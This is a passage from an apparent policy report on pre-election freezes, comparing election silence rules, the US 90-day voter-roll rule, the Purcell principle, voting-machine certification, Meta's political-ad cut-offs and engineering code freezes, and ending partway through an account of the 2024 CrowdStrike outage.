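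There is little direct evidence on whether silence periods change votes, because they usually apply to a whole country at once and leave researchers no comparable group of voters who heard the campaign continue. The best natural experiment concerns exit polls. Until France changed its law in 2005, people in some of its overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the result on the mainland. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared elections before and after the change. Knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made people who did vote more likely to back the expected winner. This is good evidence for withholding results until voting ends, but limited evidence on the effects of banning arguments or corrections.

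France also had a case where silence probably helped the target of a late attack. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential runoff, somebody posted thousands of emails and documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, with forgeries mixed in. The campaign issued a denial just before the silence began at midnight. On Saturday the national election commission asked the media not to publish the contents, and most of the French press complied. Macron won with 66% of the vote. He had been far ahead in the polls, so the leak might not have changed the result anyway. But the timing was better for him than for Šimečka, because he could respond before the silence started, while the Slovak recording appeared 12 hours after Slovakia's had begun.

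### The 90-day rule for voter rolls

The US National Voter Registration Act of 1993 contains a rule that resembles a software freeze more closely. A state must complete any program to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the deadline was 5 August. A state that holds both a primary and a general election in one year can have two of these 90-day periods, covering up to 180 days in total.

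Some changes may continue throughout the window. Officials can remove voters who ask to be removed or have died and, where state law provides for it, remove voters because of a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. They can also correct errors in registration records, such as a misspelt name. But a state can't, for example, match its whole roll against a list of people who have moved and remove everyone who appears on both.

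A federal appeals court explained the reasoning behind the 90-day rule in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014). Before the 2012 election, Florida had used government databases to look for non-citizens on its voter roll. Two US citizens whom it wrongly identified as non-citizens sued. The court held that the rule applied to programs of this kind. It reasoned that removals based on an individual inquiry are less likely to be mistaken, whereas a bulk program can wrongly remove many eligible voters at once. Voters removed earlier in the year have time to get back on the roll, but those removed shortly before an election may not find out until they try to vote.

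Under the rule, if a state discovers in September that its roll includes thousands of people who have moved away, most of those names will stay there until after the election. Congress accepted this because a wrongful removal can prevent an eligible person from voting, while an outdated entry does harm only if somebody votes under that name, which is a crime and leaves a record. The rule restricts only removals, so states can still add voters and restore people they removed by mistake.

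This makes the 90-day rule more precise than the silence rules. Alabama's law banned corrections along with accusations, and Slovakia's restricts a newspaper whether it is spreading a false claim or refuting one. The 90-day rule blocks voter-roll changes that can go wrong on a large scale but allows individual corrections. An AI developer could similarly distinguish between replacing a model and correcting one wrong polling date. The distinction is harder to draw in practice, as Virginia showed in 2024.

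### Virginia's daily removals

On 7 August 2024, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, issued an executive order on voter roll security that directed officials to compare the roll every day with state motor vehicle records. If someone on the roll appeared in those records as a non-citizen, the local registrar sent a letter giving them 14 days to confirm their citizenship. Registrars cancelled the registration of anyone who did not reply in time.

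Immigrant-rights and voting groups sued in early October, and the US Justice Department filed its own case a few days later. They argued that Virginia was running a systematic program inside the 90-day window, and that it risked removing citizens who had ticked the wrong box on a form or whose records were out of date. Virginia mainly argued that the process was individual, because each removal began with information about one particular person, and that the rule did not protect non-citizens, who had never been eligible to register.

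On 25 October Patricia Giles, a federal district judge, sided with the challengers and ordered Virginia to stop the program and restore to the roll about 1,600 people removed since 7 August. An appeals court left most of her order in place two days later. On 30 October, six days before the election, the US Supreme Court suspended the order, so Virginia could keep those people off the roll. Three of the nine justices dissented. The majority gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether they thought that the removals were individual, that the rule did not cover non-citizens, or that the judge had acted too late.

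A citizen whom Virginia had removed from the voter rolls by mistake could still register on election day and cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they have checked that the person is eligible. This didn't help people who didn't know about the option or were unwilling to go through the process at the polling station.

Virginia's first argument matters most for any rule of this kind. A daily comparison of two databases may produce only a few names at a time, and each person gets a separate letter. But the same method produces every name, so a flaw in it affects everyone in the same position. To tell whether a change is a bulk change, it is therefore better to check whether someone looked into the individual case first than to count the people affected on any one day.

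### The Purcell principle

Virginia had also argued that Judge Giles was changing the rules too close to the election. This objection comes from *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, a US Supreme Court decision of October 2006. Arizona had begun requiring voters to show identification at the polls, and an appeals court blocked the requirement, without explanation, about a month before the midterms. The Supreme Court reversed that order 18 days before the vote, without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. The justices warned that court orders, especially conflicting ones, can confuse voters and give them a reason not to vote, and that this risk increases as the election approaches.

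The *Purcell principle* grew from this decision. It holds that federal courts should ordinarily not change election rules shortly before a vote, but it has no fixed window. In February 2022 the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to keep a map of congressional districts that a lower court had blocked in January. The primary was in May, and the general election was more than nine months away. Justice Kavanaugh explained in a separate opinion that preparations for the primary were already close. He suggested that a court could still step in late if the challenger's case was "entirely clearcut", the harm would be irreparable, the challenger had not delayed unduly, and officials could make the change without significant cost, confusion or hardship.

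The Alabama case also supports the main criticism of the principle. The delay avoided confusion, but it meant that Alabama elected its members of Congress in November 2022 under a map that probably violated the Voting Rights Act by weakening the votes of Black residents. The Supreme Court upheld the lower court's finding of a probable violation in June 2023, but courts did not rerun the election.

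A similar dispute arose before the 2026 midterms. Texas adopted a new congressional map in August 2025, and a lower court blocked it on 18 November, finding that the legislature had probably drawn districts on the basis of race. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling on 4 December, four days before the deadline for candidates to register for the March primary. The majority thought the lower court had probably misjudged the evidence and criticised it for interfering in an active primary campaign. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that a state could protect an unlawful map by adopting it late enough.

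Her objection points to an imbalance in the principle, which restrains federal courts but does not stop a state legislature from changing the rules itself. The principle can therefore protect a legislature's late change from correction by those courts. Judges defend the difference by saying that elected legislatures are responsible for running elections, which may be a good reason in constitutional law. But the principle works poorly as a way of keeping conditions stable for voters, because it restricts only one of the two institutions that can disrupt those conditions.

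A court that refused all late changes to voting could also hardly ever enforce the 90-day rule. A state can break that rule only during the last 90 days before an election, so any lawsuit about a breach will be late.

Richard Hasen, the election-law scholar who named the principle, argued in *Reining in the Purcell Principle* (2016) that courts should treat the closeness of an election as one consideration among several, including the strength of the challenge and the harm of doing nothing. This approach gives less certainty than a fixed date, and the justices' disagreements show how much room it leaves for argument. But it requires judges to compare the disruption of a change with the harm of leaving things as they are.

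### Changing a certified voting machine

Election officials can't update voting machines overnight as they could ordinary computers. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has tested them. Certification is voluntary under federal law, but many states require it or rely on the same tests. Each certification covers a particular version of the hardware and software, so a manufacturer that wants to change a certified system has to go back to the laboratory.

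The amount of testing depends on the change. For a substantial change, the laboratory tests the modified parts and checks that they still work with the rest of the system. A *de minimis* change, which is too small to materially alter how the system works or how reliable it is, needs the laboratory's review and the commission's approval but not a full round of testing. In an emergency just before an election, the commission's manual allows a manufacturer to seek temporary approval for an urgent modification and complete the usual certification later.

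Officials then need to know that their machines contain the approved software. After testing, the laboratory compiles the approved source code into a final version, known as a trusted build, and calculates a *hash* for each of its files. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Officials can calculate the hashes of the files on a machine and compare them with the laboratory's. Since 2021, Texas law has required a check of this kind, in which election officials demonstrate before an election, on a representative sample of equipment, that nobody has altered the source code.

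The Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel pointed out in 2021 that if a machine calculates its own hash, malicious software on it could report the expected answer. The hash check is more trustworthy when officials copy the files and examine them on separate equipment.

A hash shows that the software is the approved version, but that version may still have faults. Officials therefore carry out a *logic and accuracy test* before each election, often in public. They mark test ballots, run them through the machines and compare the results with the known correct totals. Then they seal the equipment, so that anyone who opens it afterwards should leave a trace.

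In September 2020, one of these tests led to a late software change across Georgia. About twenty candidates were running in a special election for the US Senate, and the list filled two columns on the state's new touchscreens. During testing, officials noticed that the second column sometimes failed to appear. The manufacturer, Dominion, wrote a fix, and a test laboratory judged the change *de minimis*. Counties had to install the new software on roughly 30,000 machines with only weeks left before the vote.

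Voters and campaigners who were already suing over the security of the machines complained that the laboratory had tested the fix too superficially. They asked the federal judge in the case, Amy Totenberg, to order Georgia to use hand-marked ballots. She shared many of their concerns about the system but refused on 11 October, partly because such a large change so close to the election would cause confusion and disruption.

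Both possible changes carried risks, which officials had to weigh against the known fault. If Georgia had banned all late changes to its voting machines, it would have opened the polls with touchscreens that sometimes hid half the Senate candidates.

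## What online platforms restrict in the last days of a campaign

Some companies restrict late campaigning even though no law requires it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has blocked new political ads in the last week before every US midterm and presidential election since 2020, but ads that are already running may continue. The block applies to advertisers and leaves Meta free to change its own software, so it isn't a deployment freeze. But Meta had to answer questions that any freeze raises, such as when it ends and what counts as a change, and its answers have varied between elections.

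Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained the rule in a September 2020 post that Gruber (2020) quotes. He generally favoured answering bad speech with more speech, but said that in the final days "there may not be enough time to contest new claims". The French rule against late controversies reflects the same worry. Meta's rule also shares part of the flaw that the US Supreme Court found in Alabama's election-day ban. If a false rumour spreads in ordinary posts on the last Saturday of the campaign, the candidate can reply in a post but can't buy a new ad to reach the people who saw the rumour.

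### Four elections

Under Facebook's 2020 limits on last-minute political ads, campaigns could still change an existing ad's budget and targeting, but not its content or design, according to Reuters' *Facebook to limit last-minute political ads in final US election push* (2020). A month later, Facebook said it would also stop all political ads, old and new, once the polls closed on 3 November, to "reduce opportunities for confusion or abuse" (Facebook, 2020).

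Advertisers could expect that halt to last a week, according to Axios' *Facebook says it will block political ads after polls close* (2020), but it lasted four months. Facebook kept it in place through the weeks after Donald Trump disputed the result. The company allowed some ads around Georgia's Senate runoffs in early January, blocked them all again on 6 January, the day of the Capitol riot, and lifted the ban on 4 March 2021, as Wagner (2021) reported in *Facebook to lift political ad ban*.

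For the 2022 midterms, the company, by then called Meta, dropped the halt after the polls and tightened the rule on edits. IANS (2022), an Indian news agency, quoted Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that this would "simplify the process from the last cycle". Advertisers could still raise or lower an ad's budget and bid, change its end date, and pause or restart it. They could no longer change its targeting, and they still couldn't change its words, pictures or links. According to Meta's notice to advertisers, *Upcoming Restriction Period for US ads about social issues, elections, or politics* (Shrimanker, 2022), they also couldn't copy an ad. Under the 2020 rule, which allowed changes to targeting, a campaign could have shown an ad in one town and then, in the last week, redirected it to the whole state, where it would have been new to nearly everyone.

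Clegg said in 2022 that Meta had no plans to extend the restriction past election day, but in 2024 Meta did so. The block was due to end on the night of the vote, 5 November. The day before, Meta told advertisers that the block would last longer, and it ended late on 7 November. Meta wanted to prevent confusion and misinformation while officials were probably still counting votes, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Google went further that year and planned to block all election ads on its platforms after the last polls closed.

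Meta (2026) announced in February that it would again block new political ads before the midterms, for the reason Zuckerberg had given in 2020. According to Greenwood (2026), the block began at 12:01am Pacific time on Tuesday 27 October and was due to end at 11:59pm on election day, 3 November.

| Election | No new political ads | What advertisers could change in existing ads | After the polls closed |
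|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 October to 3 November | Spending and targeting | No political ads at all until 4 March 2021, with a break for Georgia |
| 2022 | 1 to 8 November | Bid, budget and end date; pausing and restarting | New ads allowed from 9 November |
| 2024 | 29 October to 5 November | As in 2022 | Block on new ads extended to 7 November |
| 2026 | 27 October to 3 November | As in 2022 | Block due to end on election night |

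In two of these four elections, Meta found that the close of polls was the wrong time to lift its restrictions. After voting ends, people can still spread false claims about the count, and a premature claim of victory can still do harm. An AI developer that planned to lift its freeze on election night would face the same problem if the result was close.

### How an ad qualifies

An existing ad may run during the final week if it has served at least one *impression* before the cut-off, meaning that it has appeared in a user's feed. Greenwood notes that Meta's systems can take between six and 24 hours to record an impression. An eligible ad that first appeared on the Monday could therefore be blocked on the Tuesday morning because its impression had not yet been recorded.

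Meta asks campaigns to start early. Its cut-off in 2024 was 29 October, but in *Upcoming 2024 Restriction Period for US ads*, Shrimanker (2024) advised advertisers to complete the authorisation process by 15 October and submit their ads by 22 October. A new advertiser who decided two weeks before the vote to run ads had already missed the recommended date for authorisation.

The rule also rewards campaigns for preparing ads they may never need. A campaign can write a dozen closing messages in mid-October, show each to a few people and then pause them all. On the final weekend it can look at the polls and restart whichever suits the race best. Each ad will have been in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of political advertising, for more than a week, but the library has over 18 million US entries, and an opponent is unlikely to prepare a reply to an ad that almost nobody has seen.

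In 2020, Zuckerberg accepted that campaigns could keep running ads they had bought before the final week, even if those ads contained misinformation, because journalists and fact-checkers would have had time to examine them (CNN, 2020). But a false ad can keep running after a journalist exposes it, and many of the people who see the ad won't see the article.

Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, counted more than 1,200 ads from major right-leaning pages in the week before the restriction began, apparently in 2022. Meta earned over $1.5 million from them. Some contained misleading claims, but the total doesn't show how many, and the count excluded left-leaning pages. The count is therefore better evidence that misleading ads can get in before the deadline than of how common they are.

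The argument about scrutiny is also weaker than it was in 2020. In 2025 Meta replaced its outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day*. A note appears only after contributors who usually disagree with each other approve it. That may be a sensible safeguard against bias, but approval could take longer than the time left in a campaign.

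Gautam Hans, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune (2020) that he saw no logic in starting the cut-off when voting was already well under way. The rule also applies only to ads. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, objected in the BBC's *Facebook to halt political ads after US election* that misinformation often spread through Facebook Groups, which the company's algorithms recommended to users. The fake recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia spread through ordinary posts, so a ban on new ads would not have stopped it.

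### Ads that Facebook blocked by mistake

On Tuesday 27 October 2020, the first day of the first window, a fault in Facebook's automated systems began blocking ads that the company had already approved. Joe Biden's campaign said that the fault had stopped thousands of its ads and cost it $500,000 in donations, according to *Biden campaign slams Facebook for cutting off its political ads* (Abril, 2020). Five days before the vote, the campaign complained that it couldn't tell whether its opponents were getting an unfair advantage.

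Facebook admitted that technical flaws had caused it to pause some ads "improperly", Bloomberg reported in *Facebook Says Technical Glitches Improperly Blocked Campaign Ads*. It also blamed advertisers for misunderstanding the rules. It said that the problems had affected both campaigns and that no person had blocked an ad for partisan reasons. The fault is not in dispute, but the figures for affected ads and lost donations come from the Biden campaign, which had an interest in making them sound large.

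Bolden (2020), in *Facebook’s Election Advertising Restrictions*, found ads in Facebook's Ad Library with start dates after the cut-off, which should have been impossible. These were probably old ads whose budget or targeting had been changed, as the rules then allowed, because the library gave each changed ad a new entry and a new start date. But outsiders couldn't use the library to tell them from new ads that had slipped through. Facebook had justified the window partly as a way to help the public scrutinise late ads, and its record-keeping made that harder.

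Enforcing a freeze can create a risk that is easy to miss when planning one. Facebook had to launch new software a week before the election to enforce its new rule, and that software caused the damage. An AI developer that built a special switch for its freeze would run the same risk unless it had tested the switch in a quieter month.

In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, Wallace (2026) reported that Meta suspended the No Kings protest movement's Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026. The suspension began at about 1:30pm Eastern time, at the height of the movement's day of action to encourage early voting. Meta later said that its automated security systems had detected a Claude tool reading posts and profiles in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down.

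On 10 October, two weeks before President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's runoff, his campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach. It cited an automatic translation that turned a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" into one calling him a future president. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the two men unequally. Prosecutors doubted this explanation because the errors differed between the candidates. Bolsonaro's campaign said it had suffered too.

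Meta was changing how it moderated content during this period. By June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, and it was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people. Nothing Wallace reports links either fault to a particular recent change, so a freeze on Meta's own systems might not have prevented them. Meta also promised the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours. This was more directly useful, because fixing errors quickly can matter as much as keeping systems stable in the last days of a campaign.

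### Notices from election offices

Meta counts an ad from a state election office as a political ad, so an office that wants to tell voters about a new polling place faces the same cut-off as a candidate attacking a rival. The national associations of secretaries of state and of state election directors both objected, according to Votebeat's *Facebook's political ad ban sweeps up election officials*, published before the 2022 midterms. Facebook clearly could have made an exemption, since it had previously exempted news organisations from a labelling rule for political ads.

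Gabe Rosenberg, a senior official in Connecticut's election office, wrote to Facebook that its block on new ads would stop his office from sharing information "that we didn’t know we had to share before the deadline". His office had needed to share such information in August 2020, when Tropical Storm Isaias cut off power to more than a million Connecticut households for four days before a primary. The governor changed the rules for absentee ballots, and social media was the easiest way to tell voters without electricity. The office could advertise because Facebook didn't apply its block to primaries. If the same storm had struck in the last week of October, the office could not have bought a new ad to announce the change.

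Election offices could still post for free and keep running ads they had started earlier. Meta also offers Voting Alerts, notifications that officials can send to people in their area. Officials have sent more than a billion of them. These channels reduce the problem, but they help less in a small office without a large following or anyone trained to run a social media campaign.

Meta's authorisation process already identifies who is paying for an ad, so Meta could have used it to exempt election officials. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an exception for listed official sources, such as a state's polling-place database.

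### What happened when researchers removed the ads

These drawbacks might be acceptable if late ads did serious damage. The best evidence on the ads' effects comes from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). The academic researchers worked with Meta but had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

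The researchers randomly divided 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part in the experiment, into groups. From 24 September 2020 until election day, 3 November, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads for some participants. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. The remaining participants saw the usual ads, including an average of 23 political ads a week on Facebook. The researchers then compared the groups using surveys, voting records and donation records.

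They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, belief in the election's legitimacy, views of the candidates, political participation or turnout, among either Democrats or Republicans. One reason is that campaigns mostly advertised to people who already supported them. About 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for money, while 26% tried to persuade. The large share of fundraising ads also makes the Biden campaign's complaint about lost donations more plausible.

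Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or views on legitimacy, and could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations, which is very small. They also found no detectable effect on opinions of Trump, where they could rule out anything above 0.024. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment had an effect more than eight times the 0.043 limit.

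The results for votes are less conclusive. The researchers counted net votes, so a person who switched from one candidate to the other counted as two and a new voter as one. Their best estimate was that seeing all the ads, rather than none, gained a user's own party 2 net votes per 100 people, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2. According to the voting records, the ads could have lowered turnout by as much as 3.2 percentage points or raised it by as much as 1.3.

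Such effects could decide a close state if only one party advertised, but much of the gain cancels out when both parties advertise mainly to their own side. The researchers couldn't rule out that $1,000 of advertising bought up to 30 net votes, five times the return an earlier study found for television. A campaign could therefore be right to buy the ads even though the experiment detected no effect.

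Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads for six weeks, whereas Meta's restriction blocks only new ones for one week, so their experiment did not test the restriction. During the experiment's last week, the restriction was already in force for everyone, so the comparison group shouldn't have seen any new political ads either. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a new attack ad would have had on the final weekend. The team had planned to continue into December, but the experiment ended early because Facebook unexpectedly halted political ads after the polls closed.

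Still, if removing every political ad for six weeks made so little difference on average, blocking one week's new ads probably made even less. The cut-off can therefore be justified only by the rare ad that does unusual harm, such as a false notice about voting hours in one county. An average over tens of thousands of users across the country would not reveal such an ad's effect. It would also reveal little about elections where voters' opinions are less settled, and the researchers warn that ads may matter more in less polarised contests.

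### The European Commission's guidelines

Meta's cut-off no longer has any effect in the European Union, because the company stopped running political, electoral and social issue ads there on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed the "unworkable requirements" of a new EU law on political advertising. Candidates there can still post without paying.

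In March 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission asks these companies to set up a team for each election, direct users to official voting information, and label political ads and AI-generated fakes. It suggests having some measures in place one to six months before the electoral period and keeping them for at least a month after the vote.

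For the electoral period, the Commission recommends an incident response mechanism so that senior managers can act quickly if something threatens turnout or the result. It advises companies to test generative AI systems for election risks before releasing them in stages. After the election, companies should review how well their measures worked. None of these measures is a freeze. A company that froze all changes in the last week would find it hard to follow the advice on incidents, since the right response might be to add a label or change what its algorithm recommends.

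The guidelines are recommendations, but the law behind them is binding, so a large platform that ignores them has to show that its own measures work equally well. In December 2024, after Romania annulled an election, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including its recommendation system and its policies on paid political content. In February 2025, the Commission gave national regulators a toolkit that builds on the guidelines.

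Meta's cut-off for new political ads gives opponents and journalists at least some time to examine every paid message that can run on the last day. An AI developer could seek the same benefit by freezing its model a week or more before the vote. OpenAI bans political ads in ChatGPT, but no public library records the chatbot's ordinary answers the way Meta's Ad Library records ads. People would find a fault in the frozen model that week only if they happened to ask questions that exposed it.

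## How software companies freeze changes before busy periods

Meta's cut-off for political ads restricts its advertisers, but the company has also restricted its own engineers. In a *code freeze*, a software company stops or limits changes to its programs for a set period, usually because a fault would do more damage then than usual. This is the closest existing practice to a deployment freeze, because the company that makes the changes also decides to hold them back. Companies keep detailed records of their code, so researchers have been able to count the faults a freeze would have stopped and the harmless changes it would have delayed.

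Many large technology companies freeze deployments in the last two weeks of December (Orosz, 2023, *Code Freezes*). Meta froze deployments over Black Friday, the busy shopping day after Thanksgiving, because fewer engineers were at work to repair faults and more people than usual were using its services (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*).

Dangerous changes are also hard to identify in advance because they are so rare. In one part of Meta, engineers made 181,052 changes between July and early October 2023 that led to 305 severe incidents. Meta counts an incident as severe if, for example, a core feature stops working with no workaround, or there is a serious privacy or billing problem. A complete freeze over those months would have blocked nearly 600 changes for every severe incident it prevented.

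Companies originally froze code so that they could test it thoroughly before selling it on tapes and discs, because fixing it afterwards was slow and expensive. Online services change all the time and have no single release to prepare for, so Meta ties its freezes to the calendar, according to Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. Its weekend freezes mainly delay problems until Monday, when more people are available to deal with them.

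### From blanket freezes to risk scores at Meta

At first, Meta blocked every change during its busiest periods unless the engineer got an exception. Engineers complained that this also stopped work on internal tools, where a fault would not affect the public.

Meta then tried freezing only the riskiest parts of its code. Each manager appointed an expert to list the folders and files where a change seemed most likely to cause an incident. Meta blocked changes to some of these outright. For others, the engineer had to give a reason and sometimes get the expert's approval. When Mockus and colleagues applied the lists to past data, they found that this method would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of severe incidents. That is only modestly better than chance, since holding back the same share of changes at random would catch about 27% of incidents. The lists were also crude because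 they covered every edit to a listed file, even one that altered only explanatory comments, which the computer ignores.

The third method was to score each change separately. Meta used logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates the probability of an incident as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is a fact about the change, such as how many files it touches, whether an earlier change to one of those files caused an incident, and whether the code belongs to a critical service. The b values are weights that Meta fits to its past changes. If Meta had used these scores instead of the experts' lists to hold back the same share of changes, it would have caught 60.8% of incidents rather than 38%.

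A score also lets the company decide how strict to be. Meta held back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, 10% when a fault would have a moderate effect on users, and 50% when the effect would be large, as over Black Friday. Abreu and colleagues tested these three levels on the 181,052 changes from 2023. They compared Meta's existing regression with several language models, which could read the changed code itself. The best of these was a version of Meta's Code Llama further trained on the company's past changes.

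| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Changes blocked per incident caught (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | about 160 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | about 210 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | about 350 |

The scores are much better than chance, but they don't single out the dangerous changes. Using the regression to block half of all changes would still have let through the causes of 47 of the 305 incidents, and nearly all of the blocked changes would have been harmless.

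These figures come from replaying old data, but Mockus and colleagues also report what happened when Meta used the scores in real freezes. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, the system held back 26% of changes. About a third of those went ahead anyway because the engineer gave an approved reason, and most of the rest waited until the three days ended. There were no severe incidents. During the following winter's freezes, Meta held back only 16% of changes. Engineers made 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freezes, yet there were 52% fewer severe incidents.

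The result is impressive, but it comes from comparing two winters rather than randomly chosen teams, so another change at Meta could explain part of it. Three days without an incident is also weak evidence by itself.

### What Meta does now

Meta later said that risk scores had helped it "eliminate major code freezes" (Meta, 2025). During one large event for a business partner in 2024, its engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped, and the company said the impact was minimal. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) says the company "used to" block all changes over the holidays.

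Some freezes remain, however. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Human-written changes that fall under a code freeze do not qualify.

Meta built that system because AI tools were producing code faster than people could check it. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the average change written by a person more than doubled in length. The system had put over 331,000 changes into use by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but it had picked them because they looked safe, so one would expect a low rate. The risk score, which Meta first developed to let safe changes through a freeze, now has about 20 uses. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High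 Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which is to improve the review of the riskiest changes.

Engineers have been harder to win over. They want to know why the model rates their changes as risky, and a score alone doesn't help them fix the problem. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the passages that the model had weighted most heavily. In a set of changes that had caused real outages, the top two passages included the faulty lines 54% of the time. When the researchers added the highlights to Meta's review tool, 48 of the 55 responses were negative. Annoyed people are more likely to respond, but several made specific complaints, such as that the tool highlighted routine code or test files. An AI developer that held back a release because of an unexplained score could expect similar objections from the team that built it.

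### Live sport at Prime Video

Amazon's Prime Video was still using blanket freezes in 2026. It streams National Football League games and Premier League matches to millions of people, and engineers may not be able to repair a fault before the match ends. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a model could identify the changes that needed holding back. The dataset contained 2,980 commits, or recorded code changes. Amazon's incident reviews had identified 149 of these (5%) as the cause of an incident.

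The researchers described each commit by features such as how complicated the code was and whether it broke style rules, and trained several models on these descriptions. They left out information about who had written the code, partly for privacy. The model with the best F1 score had a recall of 0.788, meaning it flagged 78.8% of all risky commits, and a precision of 0.926, meaning 92.6% of the commits it flagged were risky. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low.

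Suppose engineers have 1,000 changes ready before a match and 50 of them are risky, the same share as in the study. The model would find 0.788 × 50, or about 39, of the risky changes. Since 92.6% of the changes it flags are risky, it would flag about 43 in total. A blanket freeze would delay all 1,000 changes, 950 of them harmless. Holding back only the flagged changes would let nearly all the harmless ones go ahead, along with about 11 risky ones.

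Whether that is a good trade depends on the event. A few extra faults may be acceptable on an ordinary evening if 950 improvements are released, but during a final, one fault that stopped the stream could do more harm than all of those improvements did good that week. Kurup and colleagues intend the model to send changes to a person for review, not to block or approve them, but a reviewer who looks only at flagged changes would never see the 11 it missed.

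The precision figure also depends heavily on how common risky changes are. In the study's data, the model wrongly flagged about one in 300 harmless commits. If it had the same error rate at a company where two in 1,000 changes were dangerous, roughly the rate at Meta, about two-thirds of the changes it flagged would be harmless.

Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event. The researchers did not split their data by date, so the model could learn from commits made after the ones it was judging, which would be impossible in real use. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, to judge the commits directly, but only about 16% of those it flagged were risky, even after it had seen some examples.

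### Changes that pile up

Engineers don't stop writing code during a freeze, so finished changes accumulate and may all go out when it ends. The UK's Ministry of Justice calls these batches high risk in its guidance, and adds that the longer a change waits, the more likely it is that users will no longer need it. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, warns of a "mad rush" of changes before a freeze and a backlog after it. In *Avoid frostbite*, FireHydrant, which also sells such software, asks companies not to freeze their code for the holidays at all. Speakers on a podcast from the consultancy Thoughtworks suggested that a company that blames outages on changes may really lack faith in its own release process.

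All of this is practitioners' opinion, though some of it follows from arithmetic. If each change has a probability p of causing a severe incident, a batch of n independent changes has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of causing at least one. At the rate in Meta's 2023 data, 0.17% per change, a batch of 500 has a 57% chance. But the same 500 changes would cause as many incidents on average if they were released one at a time. Batching makes things worse if the changes interfere with each other, or if engineers take longer to find the faulty change among 500 than among three.

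There is little measured evidence of how often this happens. *The Real Cost of Holiday Feature Freeze*, by the software consultancy CroCoder, examined data from Sentry, which makes error-tracking tools. It found a bump in the second half of January and attributed it to teams clearing their backlog after the holiday freeze. The data cover one company in one winter, and people returning from holiday would probably produce a bump anyway. A summary of Orosz's survey series on SQLServerCentral, a site for database professionals, notes that freezes help staff take a break but that combining everyone's work afterwards causes problems. The results for Meta's winter freezes don't separately count incidents in the weeks after the freezes ended, so they can't settle the question either.

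A freeze that only delays an incident from December to January does little for a shop or a social network, but delay is valuable around an election, because a chatbot that gives wrong polling hours does far less harm a week after the vote. The rush before the freeze is therefore a more serious problem for an AI developer than delayed incidents are. If a team must ship its model by Friday or wait three weeks, it has a reason to cut testing short, and the freeze then locks that model in place.

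### A routine update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage with an update to Falcon, its software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The outage came from the other kind of update, which CrowdStrike treated as too routine for its full release process.

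The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, gave the program new attack patterns to look for. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code. The company sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget.

The fault began with a version of the program that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this version introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first four such rules, which CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, caused no trouble because each had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.

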